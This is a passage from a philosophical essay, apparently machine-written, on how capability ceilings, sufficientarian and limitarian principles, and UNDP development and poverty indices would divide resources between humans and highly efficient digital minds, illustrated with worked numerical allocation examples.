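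For happiness, a range like this would settle the question in the super-beneficiary's favour. Suppose a very happy human scores 1 for happiness and a super-beneficiary can score 1,000. All the other capabilities together run from 0 to 1. If happiness has a weight of w and the rest have 1 − w, then

index = w × happiness + (1 − w) × other capabilities

Raising the digital mind's happiness from 1 to 1,000 adds 999w to its index, which is about 500 if w is ½ and about 200 if w is ⅕. Taking a human from none of the other capabilities to all of them adds 1 − w, which is never more than 1. The human's gain is larger only if w is less than one in a thousand, and at that weight human happiness would hardly count.

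We could take happiness off the list, but then a miserable being would have no claim because of its misery. We could also emphasise that Nussbaum's entry is an ability. A mind that can enjoy music does not obviously have more of that ability because its enjoyment is a thousand times as intense. This reading is reasonable, but it is harder to defend if the ability comes in degrees, as Schramme thinks capabilities generally do.

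The simplest solution is to give happiness a ceiling like everything else. If happiness counts only up to 1, nobody's index can exceed 1, however heavily happiness is weighted. But minds that are very hard to please would stay below the ceiling and go on having claims.

### Enough and more than enough

Philosophers who think that justice is about everyone having enough are called *sufficientarians*. Axelsen and Nielsen use distinctions drawn by Paula Casal and Liam Shields to separate the claims sufficientarians can make.

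The *positive thesis* is that bringing everyone up to a threshold is especially important. The *negative thesis* is that inequalities above the threshold do not matter to justice. The weaker *shift thesis* is that inequalities above the threshold matter much less than those below it. A sufficientarian accepts the positive thesis and either the negative thesis or the shift thesis.

Only the negative thesis produces a ceiling. Suppose a society applies the shift thesis by counting gains above the threshold at a hundredth of their size. After this discount, what a digital mind a thousand times as efficient as a human gains from each unit of energy still counts for ten times as much as what a human below the threshold would gain. The society could then take energy from a human who does not have enough and give it to a mind that has more than enough, unless it also gave people below the threshold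 absolute priority. A larger discount would prevent this only until someone built a more efficient mind.

Sen and Nussbaum both accept some version of the positive thesis. Sen holds that it is crucially important to bring certain basic capabilities up to a certain level, and Nussbaum that it is especially important to get people above her threshold. But it would be a mistake to credit either with the negative thesis. Axelsen and Nielsen find that capability theorists rarely take a clear position on what justice requires beyond that point.

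Nussbaum comes closest to proposing a ceiling in 2006, when she wrote that political, religious and civil liberties must be equal, but that for capabilities connected with property "what seems appropriate is enough". The claim is tentative and covers only part of her list. Five years later she called it "a difficult question how far adequacy of capability requires equality of capability". She thought we could answer it only by considering each capability in turn and asking what respect for equal human dignity requires.

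Sen's interest in basic capabilities doesn't imply a ceiling on capability claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sen thinks basic capabilities are only one use of his approach, suited to identifying severe deprivation. Researchers who study basic capabilities don't measure how well people above the threshold are living, but they don't thereby deny that it matters.

Axelsen and Nielsen suggest that Sen and Nussbaum left the question open because it is hard and because they were mostly concerned with a world in which far too many people have far too little. Their own answer is that justice requires everyone to have sufficient capabilities in each central area of life, and that differences among people who have them are irrelevant to justice. They admit that for some capabilities, such as political influence, nobody has enough unless everyone has roughly the same amount.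 Someone who wants to limit a super-beneficiary's claims therefore needs an argument like theirs in addition to the capability approach. Casal has pointed out an obstacle to such arguments. If the threshold for sufficiency is low, it is hard to believe that differences above it are irrelevant, and if it is high, it is hard to believe that justice requires everyone to reach it.

### Principles that can be completely met

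The philosopher Joseph Raz made a more general claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called a principle *satiable* if people can meet it completely, and *insatiable* if they can always meet it more fully. He held that all the principles at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. He also held that they are *diminishing*, meaning roughly that their demands weaken as people come closer to meeting them.

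A principle can have one of these features without the other. If a mind's utility is the square root of its energy, the reason to give it more energy gets weaker as its energy increases but never disappears, so a principle of maximising that utility is diminishing but not satiable. A rule that everyone should have ten litres of water a day, with each litre up to the tenth equally important, is satiable but not diminishing, and it still sets a ceiling because a ceiling requires only satiability.

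Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, reports that Raz applied the distinction to happiness. Raz thought that we can completely meet a principle of making people happy, but not a principle of maximising pleasure, and he criticised utilitarians for treating the first as the second. If he is right, a digital mind that is already happy has received everything the happiness principle demands, however much more pleasure it could feel. This supports putting a ceiling on happiness, but it assumes that one can be fully happy. Someone who thinks a happy person can always be happier will see no natural stopping point.

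Raz admitted that his evidence for such a sweeping conclusion was limited. He wrote that he could support it only by showing that one popular candidate for a fundamental principle is satiable and diminishing.

Edward argues that Raz cannot consistently hold that fundamental principles must be satiable. According to Edward, the obvious reason to think so is that we ought to do only what we can do, which would make a principle that nobody could completely fulfil illegitimate. But in 2003 Raz discussed a lifeguard who sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and cannot save them all. Raz reasoned that each life is equally valuable, so the lifeguard has reason to save all five. Because it is best to come as close as possible to full compliance with reason, the lifeguard should save the three. On this account we can have reason to do the impossible, so Edward concludes that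 Raz can no longer rule out insatiable principles.

This objection seems to confuse a demand that nobody can currently meet with one that could never be completely met. One lifeguard cannot save all five people, but five rescues would completely meet the demand, and a second lifeguard might make them possible. No number of lifeguards could completely meet a demand for as much pleasure as possible. A principle can therefore be satiable even if nobody can currently satisfy it. Edward anticipates a distinction like this and doubts that it would help, but doesn't say why. The objection does succeed against anyone who defends satiable principles only on the ground that we cannot be required to do the impossible, so a defender of ceilings needs a different reason.

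A ceiling also doesn't settle whom the lifeguard should save first, since it only sets the point at which each swimmer's claim would end. If society followed Raz and came as close as possible to meeting every claim, it might help whichever beings took the fewest resources to help.

### A formula for a ceiling

Let r be the amount of resources a being needs to reach the ceiling for some capability. If it has x units, its level of that capability, as a share of the ceiling, is

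c(x) = min(1, x/r)

The expression takes the smaller of 1 and x/r. Suppose a human needs 40 units of energy to reach the ceiling. Then c is 0.5 with 20 units, 1 with 40, and still 1 with 4,000. A digital mind that is a thousand times as efficient needs 0.04 units, so with 40 units its x/r is 1,000 but its c is still 1.

No being can claim more than r units of energy, and efficiency lowers r, so a more efficient being now has a smaller total claim instead of a larger one. Below the ceiling, energy adds benefit at a rate of 1/r per unit, which is 25 for the digital mind and 0.025 for the human, so it still does more good when it goes to the digital mind. But after 0.04 units, more energy does not benefit the mind for the purposes of justice.

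The straight line up to the ceiling is a simplification. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* describes a study in which Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi used a Chilean household survey to test whether income could stand in for health, schooling and child nutrition. Income alone did not explain who fell short. Its effect was highly non-linear and depended on the characteristics of the person, household and region. A realistic curve would therefore bend, and r would differ between beings. The ceiling holds for any curve that reaches 1 and stays there.

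Some disadvantages, such as blindness, may be impossible to correct fully even with specialised help. If so, c stays below 1 however much the person receives. The formula then gives no reason to stop spending, so a society would need another rule to limit the claim.

Each capability has its own r, and a being with several is saturated only when every c equals 1. If each capability needs separate resources, the being's total claim is the sum of those amounts, so ten capabilities that need 4 units each give a total of 40. We should not replace the separate levels with their average. A person with nine capabilities at 1 and political freedom at 0 has an average of 0.9, but on Nussbaum's view the other nine do not make up for the missing one.

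### The ceilings in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) already uses ceilings to measure capabilities. Its Human Development Index scores countries on health, education and income, and treats each score as a rough measure of people's capabilities in that area. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) came out on 1 December 2026, but the values below come from the previous edition, which scores countries for 2023. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), a country scores 0 on an indicator at the minimum and 1 at the maximum.

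| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | UNDP's reason for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | A realistic target for many countries over the last 30 years |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | Equivalent to a master's degree in most countries |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | The projected maximum for 2025 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Further income should not directly raise a country's score or rank |

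For health and education, the score is the distance from the minimum divided by the distance from minimum to maximum. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores. For income, UNDP uses logarithms, because it expects each additional dollar to expand capabilities by less than the one before:

income score = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

The index is the geometric mean of the three scores, that is, the cube root of their product.

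Norway is a useful example because it exceeds two of the maximums. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives it a life expectancy of 83.3 years, 18.8 expected and 13.1 mean years of schooling, and an income of $112,710 per person. The calculation is then:

- Health: (83.3 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.974
- Education: expected schooling counts as 18 years and scores 1, mean schooling scores 13.1/15 = 0.873, and the average is 0.937
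- Income: $112,710 counts as $75,000 and scores 1
- Index: (0.974 × 0.937 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.970

This matches the published figure. Without the maximums, Norway would score 0.959 for education and 1.062 for income, and its index would be 0.997. With them, its average income could fall by a third without changing its score.

The logarithm in UNDP's income score makes the returns to income diminish, but only the maximum stops further income from raising the score. With the logarithm alone, every doubling of income would add another 0.105, however rich the country already was.

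None of UNDP's reasons for its maximums is an argument that more would be unimportant. The maximum for mean schooling is a forecast of what countries would achieve. The reason for the income maximum explains why there is one, but not why it is $75,000. Life expectancy in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino has exceeded the maximum of 85 years, and UNDP does not suggest that people there have no further interest in living longer. It describes the maximums as "aspirational targets" and uses them to compare countries, not to decide what anyone can claim.

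In its Gender Development Index, UNDP sets the maximum life expectancy at 87.5 years for women and 82.5 for men, to allow for women's average biological advantage of five years. A life expectancy of 82.5 years therefore gives men a score of 1 and women a score of 0.92. This is a precedent for taking biology into account when setting a ceiling, though only among humans.

The index would not work as a limit on super-beneficiaries, because UNDP averages people's incomes before applying the maximum. In a country of two people with incomes of $1,000 and $149,000, the average is $75,000, so the country scores 1 for income. If UNDP scored each person first, the poorer one would get 0.35 and the richer one 1, for an average of 0.67. A few very rich digital minds could similarly make a whole population appear to have reached the maximum.

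UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version of the index. It multiplies the income score by the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary average, which would reduce this country's score from 1 to about 0.16. The lower score reveals the problem, but it would fall further if the richer person's income rose, even though the poorer person would lose nothing. A measure based on the negative thesis would instead apply the ceiling to each person separately.

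### Ceilings in the measurement of poverty

UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index measures household poverty using a method designed by Sabina Alkire and James Foster. The index has ten indicators, each with a cutoff. A household below a cutoff is *deprived* on that indicator, and a household at or above it is not, no matter how far above it is.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) classes a household as deprived in schooling if no member old enough to have completed six years of school has done so. A household is deprived in nutrition if any member up to the age of 70 for whom there is information is undernourished. The two health and two education indicators each have a weight of 1/6, and the six living-standards indicators each have a weight of 1/18. A household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least 1/3.

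Suppose a family has an undernourished child, nobody with six years of schooling, no electricity, and only wood to cook with. Its deprivation score is

1/6 + 1/6 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 4/9, or about 0.44

so the family is poor. If a daughter completes her sixth year of school, the score falls to 5/18, or about 0.28, and the family no longer counts as poor. If she goes on to earn a doctorate, the score stays the same. And her doctorate could not have compensated for the child's hunger, because a household cannot use a surplus on one indicator to cancel a deprivation on another.

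UNDP calculates the index for a whole population by multiplying the share of people who are poor by their average deprivation score. In 2026 it found that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered, or 18.9%, were poor. The other 5.1 billion could become much richer without changing the index.

The cutoffs also hide progress below them. A household whose most educated member has five years of schooling counts as deprived, just like one where nobody has been to school. Alkire and Foster offer another version for data that come in meaningful amounts, which measures how far short people fall. If a person has achieved y and the cutoff is z, the gap is 1 − y/z below the cutoff and zero above it. This is the same as

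gap = 1 − min(1, y/z)

so the gap is what remains when we subtract from 1 the kind of capped score used in c(x). One difference is that y is what a person has achieved, while x is the resources they have, so c(x) also takes account of how efficiently someone converts resources.

People can use this method without accepting the negative thesis, since those who measure poverty may also care about inequality among people who are not poor. UNDP stops counting schooling at six years when it measures poverty, and at an average of fifteen when it measures development. Both cutoffs are reasonable for their purposes, but they would give very different answers about when a digital mind has had enough education.

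## Dividing a fixed budget when claims have a ceiling

A ceiling fixes how much each being can claim, but not how to divide a budget that may be larger or smaller than the total of all claims. In an invented example, four humans and fifty digital minds share a supply of energy. Each human needs 100 units to reach the ceiling in every capability that counts, and each digital mind needs 1. A being's *level* is the share of its ceiling it has reached, as in the formula c(x) = min(1, x/r), so it never exceeds 1.

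Welfare has no ceiling in the example. Each unit of energy adds 0.01 to a human's welfare and 1 to a digital mind's, however much they already have. Welfare and level are therefore equal up to the ceiling and differ only above it. The example also assumes that the same level is enough for both humans and digital minds, which is open to doubt.

### Five hundred units, then three hundred

Suppose there are 500 units of energy. A utilitarian gives them all to the digital minds, for a total welfare of 500, since the same energy would produce only 5 among the humans. The total is the same however the minds divide the energy among themselves.

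If only gains up to the ceiling count, the humans need 400 units to reach it and the minds need 50. Those 450 units bring everyone to the ceiling, and nobody has a claim to the other 50. This holds whether we add up levels or help the worst-off first, because everyone at a level of 1 is the best possible result on either rule.

The rules divide the budget differently once it falls below 450. With a budget of 300, maximising the sum of everyone's levels gives the first 50 units to the digital minds, because each unit adds 1 to the sum if it goes to them and only 0.01 if it goes to the humans. The humans get the remaining 250. Leximin brings everyone to two thirds of the ceiling, which takes about 267 units for the humans and 33 for the minds. A third rule, which philosophers call the headcount rule, brings as many beings as possible to the ceiling.

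| Rule, with 300 units | Each human gets | Each mind gets | Sum of levels | Beings at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 0 | 6, if they share equally | 50 | 50 |
| Maximise the sum of levels | 62.5, if they share equally | 1 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Headcount | 100 for two of them, with 50 units to spare | 1 | 52 to 52.5 | 52 |
| Leximin | 66.7 | 0.67 | 36 | 0 |

When we maximise the sum of levels, the minds still get priority because they are more efficient, but each reaches its ceiling after a single unit. As a result of this priority, each human gets about 4 units less than under leximin. If the minds were ten times as efficient, they would need only 5 units between them, leaving 295 for the humans. Under the utilitarian rule with diminishing returns, greater efficiency instead left humans with less.

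This protection has limits. With a budget of 40 units, the sum of levels is greatest if the minds get everything, and a larger digital population would get more at any budget. The straight line from 0 to 1 also ignores survival thresholds. Suppose a human with fewer than 70 units dies. Keeping all four humans alive uses 280 of the 300 units and leaves each mind at a level of 0.4. Leximin favours this because the alternative leaves a dead human at 0. But maximising the sum of levels would still saturate the minds first, and the remaining 250 units can keep only three humans alive. Moving 30 units to save the fourth would lower the minds' total by 30 and raise the humans' total by only 0.3. If a mind at 0.4 is merely uncomfortable, letting the fourth human die seems terrible for the humans. If a mind also stops running without its full unit, the choice is between one human life and thirty digital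 ones, and it is much less clear what to do.

One compromise, called *prioritarianism*, is to give extra weight to gains for the worse-off. Any such weight favors splitting the four humans' 250 units equally, whereas the plain sum is just as high if two of them take 100 each and a third takes 50. But only an extreme weight would move energy from the minds to the humans. A gain at a level of 0.625 would have to matter over a hundred times as much as a gain just below the ceiling.

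Defenders of thresholds disagree about which rule to use when there isn't enough for everyone. *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency* (Corvino 2019) describes three people with 20, 28 and 65 units, a threshold of 70, and 3 units to give away. A prioritarian would help the poorest. Corvino expects most sufficientarians to agree if more resources will follow, but thinks some might prefer to bring the third person close to the threshold if no more will come for a long time. He considers both choices compatible with sufficientarianism.

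Stein's utilitarian critique *Nussbaum* (2009) illustrates the problem with years of life. Without help, one person would die forty years short of a normal lifespan, and we could give her twenty more years. Another would die fifty years short, and we could give him five. Two others would each die two years short, and we could give both of them those two years. Maximising the benefit favours the first person, helping the worst-off favours the second, and the headcount rule favours the pair. Nussbaum offers no principle for choosing. She holds that if a society cannot bring everyone up to the threshold, justice has not been fully done, and what to do next is "a purely practical question". Stein objects that deciding who should get a scarce transplant organ is surely a question of justice. Dividing the 300 units is also a question of justice, and Nussbaum's ceiling alone would not determine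 whether the humans or the minds should go first.

### The fifty units nobody can claim

With the full budget of 500, there are 50 units left over. According to the negative thesis, how people divide them is not a matter of justice. They could sell the energy, hold a lottery for it or leave it in the ground.

Many philosophers find this unsatisfying and add a second rule for those who have enough. Corvino reports that Roger Crisp suggested utilitarianism as this rule. Crisp would allow no trade-offs across the threshold, except that a trivial benefit to someone below it does not take priority over a substantial benefit to someone above it.

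Corvino proposes *quiescent sufficiency*, which treats the threshold as an emergency measure. Anyone below it has absolute priority. Once everyone has enough, the threshold stops applying and another principle governs the rest of the distribution, until somebody falls below again or new needs require a new threshold. Suppose three people have 20, 40 and 50 units and the threshold is 25. With four units to distribute, the poorest person gets all of them. With six, the poorest gets five, and the other principle decides who gets the last one. Corvino leaves this principle open, mentioning egalitarianism, utilitarianism, prioritarianism and libertarianism as candidates.

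When some of the beings are super-beneficiaries, a great deal depends on which of these we choose. Here is what four rules would do with the spare 50 units:

- If we maximise welfare, the digital minds get all 50.
- If we try to make everyone's total holdings more equal, the minds also get all 50, because they have 1 unit each and the humans have 100.
- If we divide the surplus into equal slices, everyone gets 0.93 units, and the minds get 46 of the 50 because there are more of them.
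- If we equalise welfare, the humans get 44 and the minds get 6.

Only the last of these rules favours the humans, and it does so because they are bad at turning energy into welfare. Equalising welfare rewards expensive tastes for the same reason. This is hard to defend here because nobody in the example lacks anything important.

The utilitarian rule changes the division most as a society grows richer. The humans keep their 400 units and the minds get everything else, so the humans' share approaches zero. In a society with 4 million units, it is 0.01%.

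That is also the humans' share in a compromise Shulman and Bostrom consider, which would give the other 99.99% to super-beneficiaries. A utilitarian who adds up welfare should regard this compromise as about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and ordinary humans may not find it much worse than having everything themselves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it worth making both extremes less likely to make the compromise more likely. This would hedge against moral error, respect differences in people's moral views, and reduce the risk of conflict.

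The compromise gives humans a percentage of the budget, while applying a ceiling and then utilitarianism gives them a fixed amount. The table compares the total the four humans receive under each approach.

| Total energy | Ceiling first, then maximise welfare | 0.01% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 4 million | 400 | 400 |
| 4 billion | 400 | 400,000 |

A 0.01% share would leave humans to starve in a poor society, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend it only for a very rich one. In a society with 4 billion units, it would give each human a thousand times what they need to reach the ceiling. A cautious society could promise humans either 0.01% or enough to reach the ceiling, whichever is larger.

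But the two policies rest on different reasons. Under a ceiling, the humans are owed the first 400 units and have no claim to more. Shulman and Bostrom defend the split that gives humans 0.01% as a wise compromise, whether or not the correct moral theory would recommend it, and do not argue that humans are owed that share. Someone who accepts the ceiling but thinks humans should also share in the wealth of a rich future needs either a reason that doesn't depend on what humans are owed, such as the value of compromise, or a higher ceiling.

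### Ending claims without limiting wealth

So far nobody has owned any of the energy in advance. Suppose instead that the fifty minds start with 8 units each and the four humans with 25 each, for the same total of 500. The humans have a claim to 300 more units, and the minds have no claim to more. This doesn't mean the minds must give anything up, because the ceiling limits only what they can claim, not how much they can own.

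*Limitarianism* does limit wealth. Robeyns (2023) defines it in *Having Too Much* as the view that nobody should have more resources than they need to flourish fully in life. Money above that point doesn't help its owner flourish, so Robeyns gives it "zero moral weight" for the owner and argues that it should go to those with urgent needs. In the example, the minds have 350 units more than they need, which is enough to bring all the humans to the ceiling with 50 units left over.

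Robeyns (2023) explains in *Why Limitarianism?* that sufficientarians ask what people are owed, while limitarians ask what those above a limit owe to others. Suppose the lower, middle and upper classes have 10, 30 and 60 units, the poverty line is 20, and nobody needs more than 50 to flourish. A sufficientarian could end poverty by taking 5 units each from the middle and upper classes. A limitarian would take all 10 from the upper class, which can lose that much without flourishing any less.

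The political theorist Breena Holland uses the phrase "capability ceilings" for another kind of limit. Robeyns explains that these ceilings restrict what people may do when their actions could push others below a minimum, as when drilling for gas contaminates the local water. A saturated mind could have no further claims and own a great deal, yet still be subject to one of Holland's ceilings.

Robeyns adjusts the limit for people who need more. She measures wealth roughly as a household's after-tax income, including the estimated annual yield on its assets, corrected for household size and multiplied by a conversion factor. The factor is 1 for someone fully able to turn income into valuable functionings and lower for someone with a severe impairment. A person with a factor of 0.5 can have twice the income before counting as rich. The adjustment covers needs, such as an electric wheelchair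 for a person who cannot walk, but not expensive tastes, such as a scooter that an able-bodied person buys for fun.

Robeyns had humans in mind. If we extended the scale to the digital minds in the example and kept a factor of 1 for humans, the minds would have a factor of 100. A mind with 2 units would then have too much, while a human with 90 would not yet have enough. This is consistent, but it would require more of super-beneficiaries than of human billionaires. Robeyns assumes that a billionaire's last million adds little or nothing to flourishing, whereas a super-beneficiary might gain an enormous amount of welfare from its second unit. Robeyns accepts that a rich person's flourishing might still be rising, but replies that a political community can decide to give the increase no value.

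A limitarian might also take the 50 units that remain with the minds once everyone has enough, depending on the reason for the limit. One of the two reasons Robeyns gives, the argument from unmet urgent needs, applies only if money would help with extreme poverty, other serious deprivation, or urgent collective problems such as climate change. In a world without injustice or suffering that anyone could relieve, limitarianism would not require any redistribution. If nobody in the example has any other urgent needs, then under this argument the minds may keep their 50 units, or their 99.99%.

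The second argument is about democracy. Following the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, Robeyns describes how rich people can fund politicians, influence which candidates and issues get attention, buy media outlets and think tanks, and threaten to move their businesses elsewhere. They can do this without flourishing any less, since they are spending money they don't need. Campaign finance laws only partly help, because rich people also have informal access to those in power. This argument could apply even if nobody were poor, as long as wealth could still buy influence.

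A wealth limit meant to protect democracy may need to depend on what others have. Robeyns accepts that large inequalities are what threaten political equality, and that this may be a reason for a relative limit. *Limitarianism and relative thresholds* (2025) argues that a fixed standard of full flourishing does not match the reasons Robeyns gives for limiting wealth. With 99.99% of all resources, super-beneficiaries would be far above any plausible relative limit. Shulman and Bostrom see a related danger. They think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well than to stop either side from trampling the other later. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. Humans would then depend on the good will of those minds to keep their 400 units, since the minds would be able to take them.

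### When humans are expensive

The humans are 7% of the beings in the example, but they need 89% of the energy required to bring everyone to their ceiling. This puts them in the position of Sen's disabled man, who needs more resources than his neighbours to achieve the same capabilities. Shulman and Bostrom similarly point out that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

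This comparison suggests that supporting humans would be permissible. A capability ceiling makes that support something humans can claim, without favouring them as a species. Shulman and Bostrom argue that protecting humans from large numbers of cheap digital minds would seem to require privileges for humans, limits on how fast the minds can reproduce, or both. With a fixed population of fifty minds, we need neither. The humans receive a hundred times as much energy only because they need that much to reach the same level.

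A utilitarian may still ask why anyone should spend 100 units on one human when the same energy could saturate a hundred digital minds. If every existing mind is already saturated, a defender of the ceiling can reply that the energy has no better use, but the objection is harder to answer when energy is scarce. Stein considers a poor country that can pay for either a personal assistant for one disabled child or a teacher for thirty other children. He thinks it should obviously hire the teacher, and that Nussbaum's own policy recommendations imply the same. With only 300 units, the humans are like the child who needs an assistant, and Stein's reasoning would put the digital minds first.

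Stein's main objection concerns people who can never reach the threshold. Nussbaum's first capability is to live to the end of a human life of normal length. Some people have illnesses that will prevent this no matter how much is spent, but another doctor or research project could nearly always give them a little more time or a slightly better chance. If claims below the threshold have absolute priority, a society must keep spending on these people long after the money has stopped doing much good. Stein calls these claims *insatiable entitlements*. The economist Kenneth Arrow had a similar worry about medical procedures that could keep people barely alive at a cost that would impoverish everyone else.

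One such claim can absorb everything the others leave, however large the budget. Suppose one of the four humans falls ill, and her level with x units is now x/(x + 100). With 100 units she reaches 0.5, with 900 she reaches 0.9, and no amount brings her to 1. The other three humans and the fifty minds still need 350 units in total. If we maximise the sum of levels with a budget of 500, the others all reach the ceiling, and she gets the remaining 150 and reaches 0.6. With a budget of a million units, she would get 999,650 of them, and the last would raise her level by about one ten-billionth.

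Leximin spreads the loss over more people. With 500 units, it would give her 250 and bring everyone to about 0.71, raising her from 0.6 and lowering fifty-three others from 1. Stein gives a starker example. If newborn babies who are about to die count as the worst-off, a rule that always puts the worst-off first would require spending a million dollars to give one of them an extra minute of life.

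Nussbaum could try to avoid the problem by lowering the threshold, but Stein replies that a single threshold for everyone would have to be ridiculously low. Nussbaum rejects separate thresholds for people with severe disabilities because they would make it too easy for a society to give up on anyone who is difficult and expensive to help. Stein also argues that if we lowered a person's threshold whenever the cost was too high for the gain, we would be using the utilitarian principle to limit claims after all.

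Stein's objection is weaker against a rule that maximises the sum of levels than against leximin, because the sum rule helps everyone who can benefit more before it spends the remainder on the person who gains very little. But even the sum rule would spend energy on her tiny gains when it could do a great deal for others above the ceiling. Quiescent sufficiency has the same problem, because its threshold still applies while she is below it. Corvino makes an exception only for people whom we cannot reach or who cannot convert the resources at all.

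Crisp's exception for trivial benefits seems more promising. We could stop giving her energy once another unit would do almost nothing for her, and only then count gains above the ceiling. But we would have to judge whether a benefit is trivial by what it does for the person who receives it. If we compared it with what a super-beneficiary could gain from the same energy, almost anything we could do for a human might seem trivial.

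### Claims from far below the ceiling

A digital mind can also be far below the ceiling, in which case the ceiling doesn't limit its claims. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) imagines a being who lives for an extremely long time, cannot die, and suffers immensely at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torturous agony. A utilitarian would give this being all of a large pile of resources that nobody owns yet. Chappell finds this very plausible, even though one individual's interests would outweigh everyone else's.

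If so, Nozick's utility monster can't be so objectionable just because one being's claim is so large. Chappell offers two other explanations. One is that people cannot really imagine unlimited happiness, so they picture a being who is already doing well and would become only slightly happier. There may well be a limit to how good a life can be, but he sees no plausible limit to how bad suffering can be when it adds up over time. The other explanation is that people have prioritarian intuitions. They think benefits matter less when they go to someone already well off, which describes Nozick's monster but not the suffering one.

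A capability ceiling fits both explanations fairly well, since it ends the claims of those who are doing well and keeps the claims of the deprived. On either explanation, those remaining claims could be very large. Suppose we add to the original example a fifty-first mind, whose suffering puts it at a level of −1,000, and each unit of energy raises its level by 2. With a budget of 500, both leximin and the rule that maximises the sum of levels would give this mind all the energy, which would raise it to 0 and leave nothing for the humans and the other minds.

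We could prevent this by setting a floor of 0 on levels, as the formula c(x) does. But then a mind in agony would count as no worse off than one that merely lacked everything on the list, and relieving its agony would count for nothing until its level rose above 0. That seems much worse than letting it have a large claim. Unlike the claim of Nozick's monster, the suffering mind's claim ends, in this case after 500.5 units, so a budget of 950.5 would be enough for everyone.

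Chappell thinks the utilitarian answer is much less obviously right, though still defensible, if relieving the suffering would require taking what humans already have, and even ending humanity a few years early. He also mentions a problem raised by the philosopher Theron Pummer. If one being is so much worse off than the rest of us that its interests have overwhelming priority, the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to everyone else. Leximin has the most extreme form of this problem because it ignores how much the better-off lose.

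Chappell discusses a case in which one being has a welfare of −220 and nine others are at −200. There are ten resources, and each can relieve two points of suffering for the first being or one point for any of the others. If each being gets one, the first ends up at −218 and the others at −199. If the first being gets all ten, everyone ends up at −200. Some people would rather spread benefits widely, but Chappell prefers giving all ten to the first being, because treating people identically seems unfair when some of them need more. A society that agreed with him would have to be willing to give most of its energy to whichever digital minds were suffering most.

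A mind can also have great needs without suffering. Suppose the fifty-first mind starts at 0 instead, and needs 10,000 units to reach the ceiling. If we maximise the sum of levels with a budget of 500, this mind is served last and gets only the 50 units that nobody else can claim. Leximin would bring everyone to just under 5% of the ceiling, giving this mind about 478 units and leaving about 22 for everyone else together. Leximin therefore protects humans very badly from minds that need much more than they do, although it protects them well from minds that need less.

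These needs, unlike human needs, would depend on designers' decisions before the mind exists. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without producing superhumanly bad lives, and that any compromise should include preventing them, even if humans must give something up. Someone who relies on a capability ceiling has a further reason to agree, because one such mind could use up the energy meant to bring everyone else to the ceiling.

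## Copies, speed and length of life

A ceiling limits what one digital mind can claim, but it does not limit how many minds there are. Suppose there are still four humans who need 100 units each and a budget of 500, but the number of digital minds, n, grows from the original fifty. Each new mind needs 1 unit, so it takes 400 + n units to bring everyone to the ceiling. The budget is large enough for a hundred minds. Beyond that, leximin brings everyone to the same level:

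level = 500 / (400 + n)

If we maximise the sum of levels instead, the humans share whatever is left once the minds are saturated.

| Digital minds | Level of everyone under leximin | Each human gets, under leximin | Each human gets, if we maximise the sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 83 | 75 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 56 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 36 | 0 |
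| 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under leximin, a human always gets a hundred times as much energy as a digital mind, but with a million digital minds even that is almost nothing. A utilitarian would have given the humans nothing if there had been only one digital mind, so the ceiling does help, but it stops helping once there are enough minds.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so. A large population may produce most of the world's well-being even if neither its members nor the group as a whole is efficient. Mathers allows that their discussion of reproduction may just be in the wrong section. Shulman and Bostrom do distinguish the two problems in their abstract, so the confusion seems to be mostly one of labelling. The distinction still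 matters because a capability ceiling stops a single mind from outweighing a human by benefiting so much, but does not stop a million minds from outweighing a human together.

New minds might also add to the budget by working. If each produces p units, there is enough for everyone as long as 500 + pn is at least 400 + n, or

n × (1 − p) ≤ 100

When p is 0.9, the budget can support a thousand minds at the ceiling, and when p is 1 or more, it can support any number. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to expect a lower p. If people keep making minds for as long as it pays, competition could push wages down to what it costs to keep a mind running. If that cost is 0.2 units, each new mind earns 0.2 units and has a claim to another 0.8, so the budget can support only 125 minds. Shulman and Bostrom say that such population growth would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable". The total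 would have no upper limit, even though each mind's claim would still be satiable in Raz's sense.

### Equal payments and equal levels

The same arithmetic applies to Shulman and Bostrom's example of a basic income that falls below what a human needs to survive. If a government divides 500 units equally among four humans and a thousand digital minds, everyone gets about 0.5 units. This is about half of each digital mind's ceiling and half a percent of each human's.

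Mathers objects that a government can pay people different amounts without discriminating against anyone. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people consider this unfair to those who are not disabled. By the same reasoning, a government could pay humans more than digital minds because humans cost more to keep alive. A capability theorist would also recommend this. Payments that bring everyone to the same level would give each human 36 units instead of 0.5.

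36 units may still be too little to live on. Mathers sets aside whether a government could afford an adequate income for humans alongside a very large digital population. Higher payments for those with greater needs account for humans' higher living costs, but they can't make up for a budget that is too small for everyone.

### What counts as one mind

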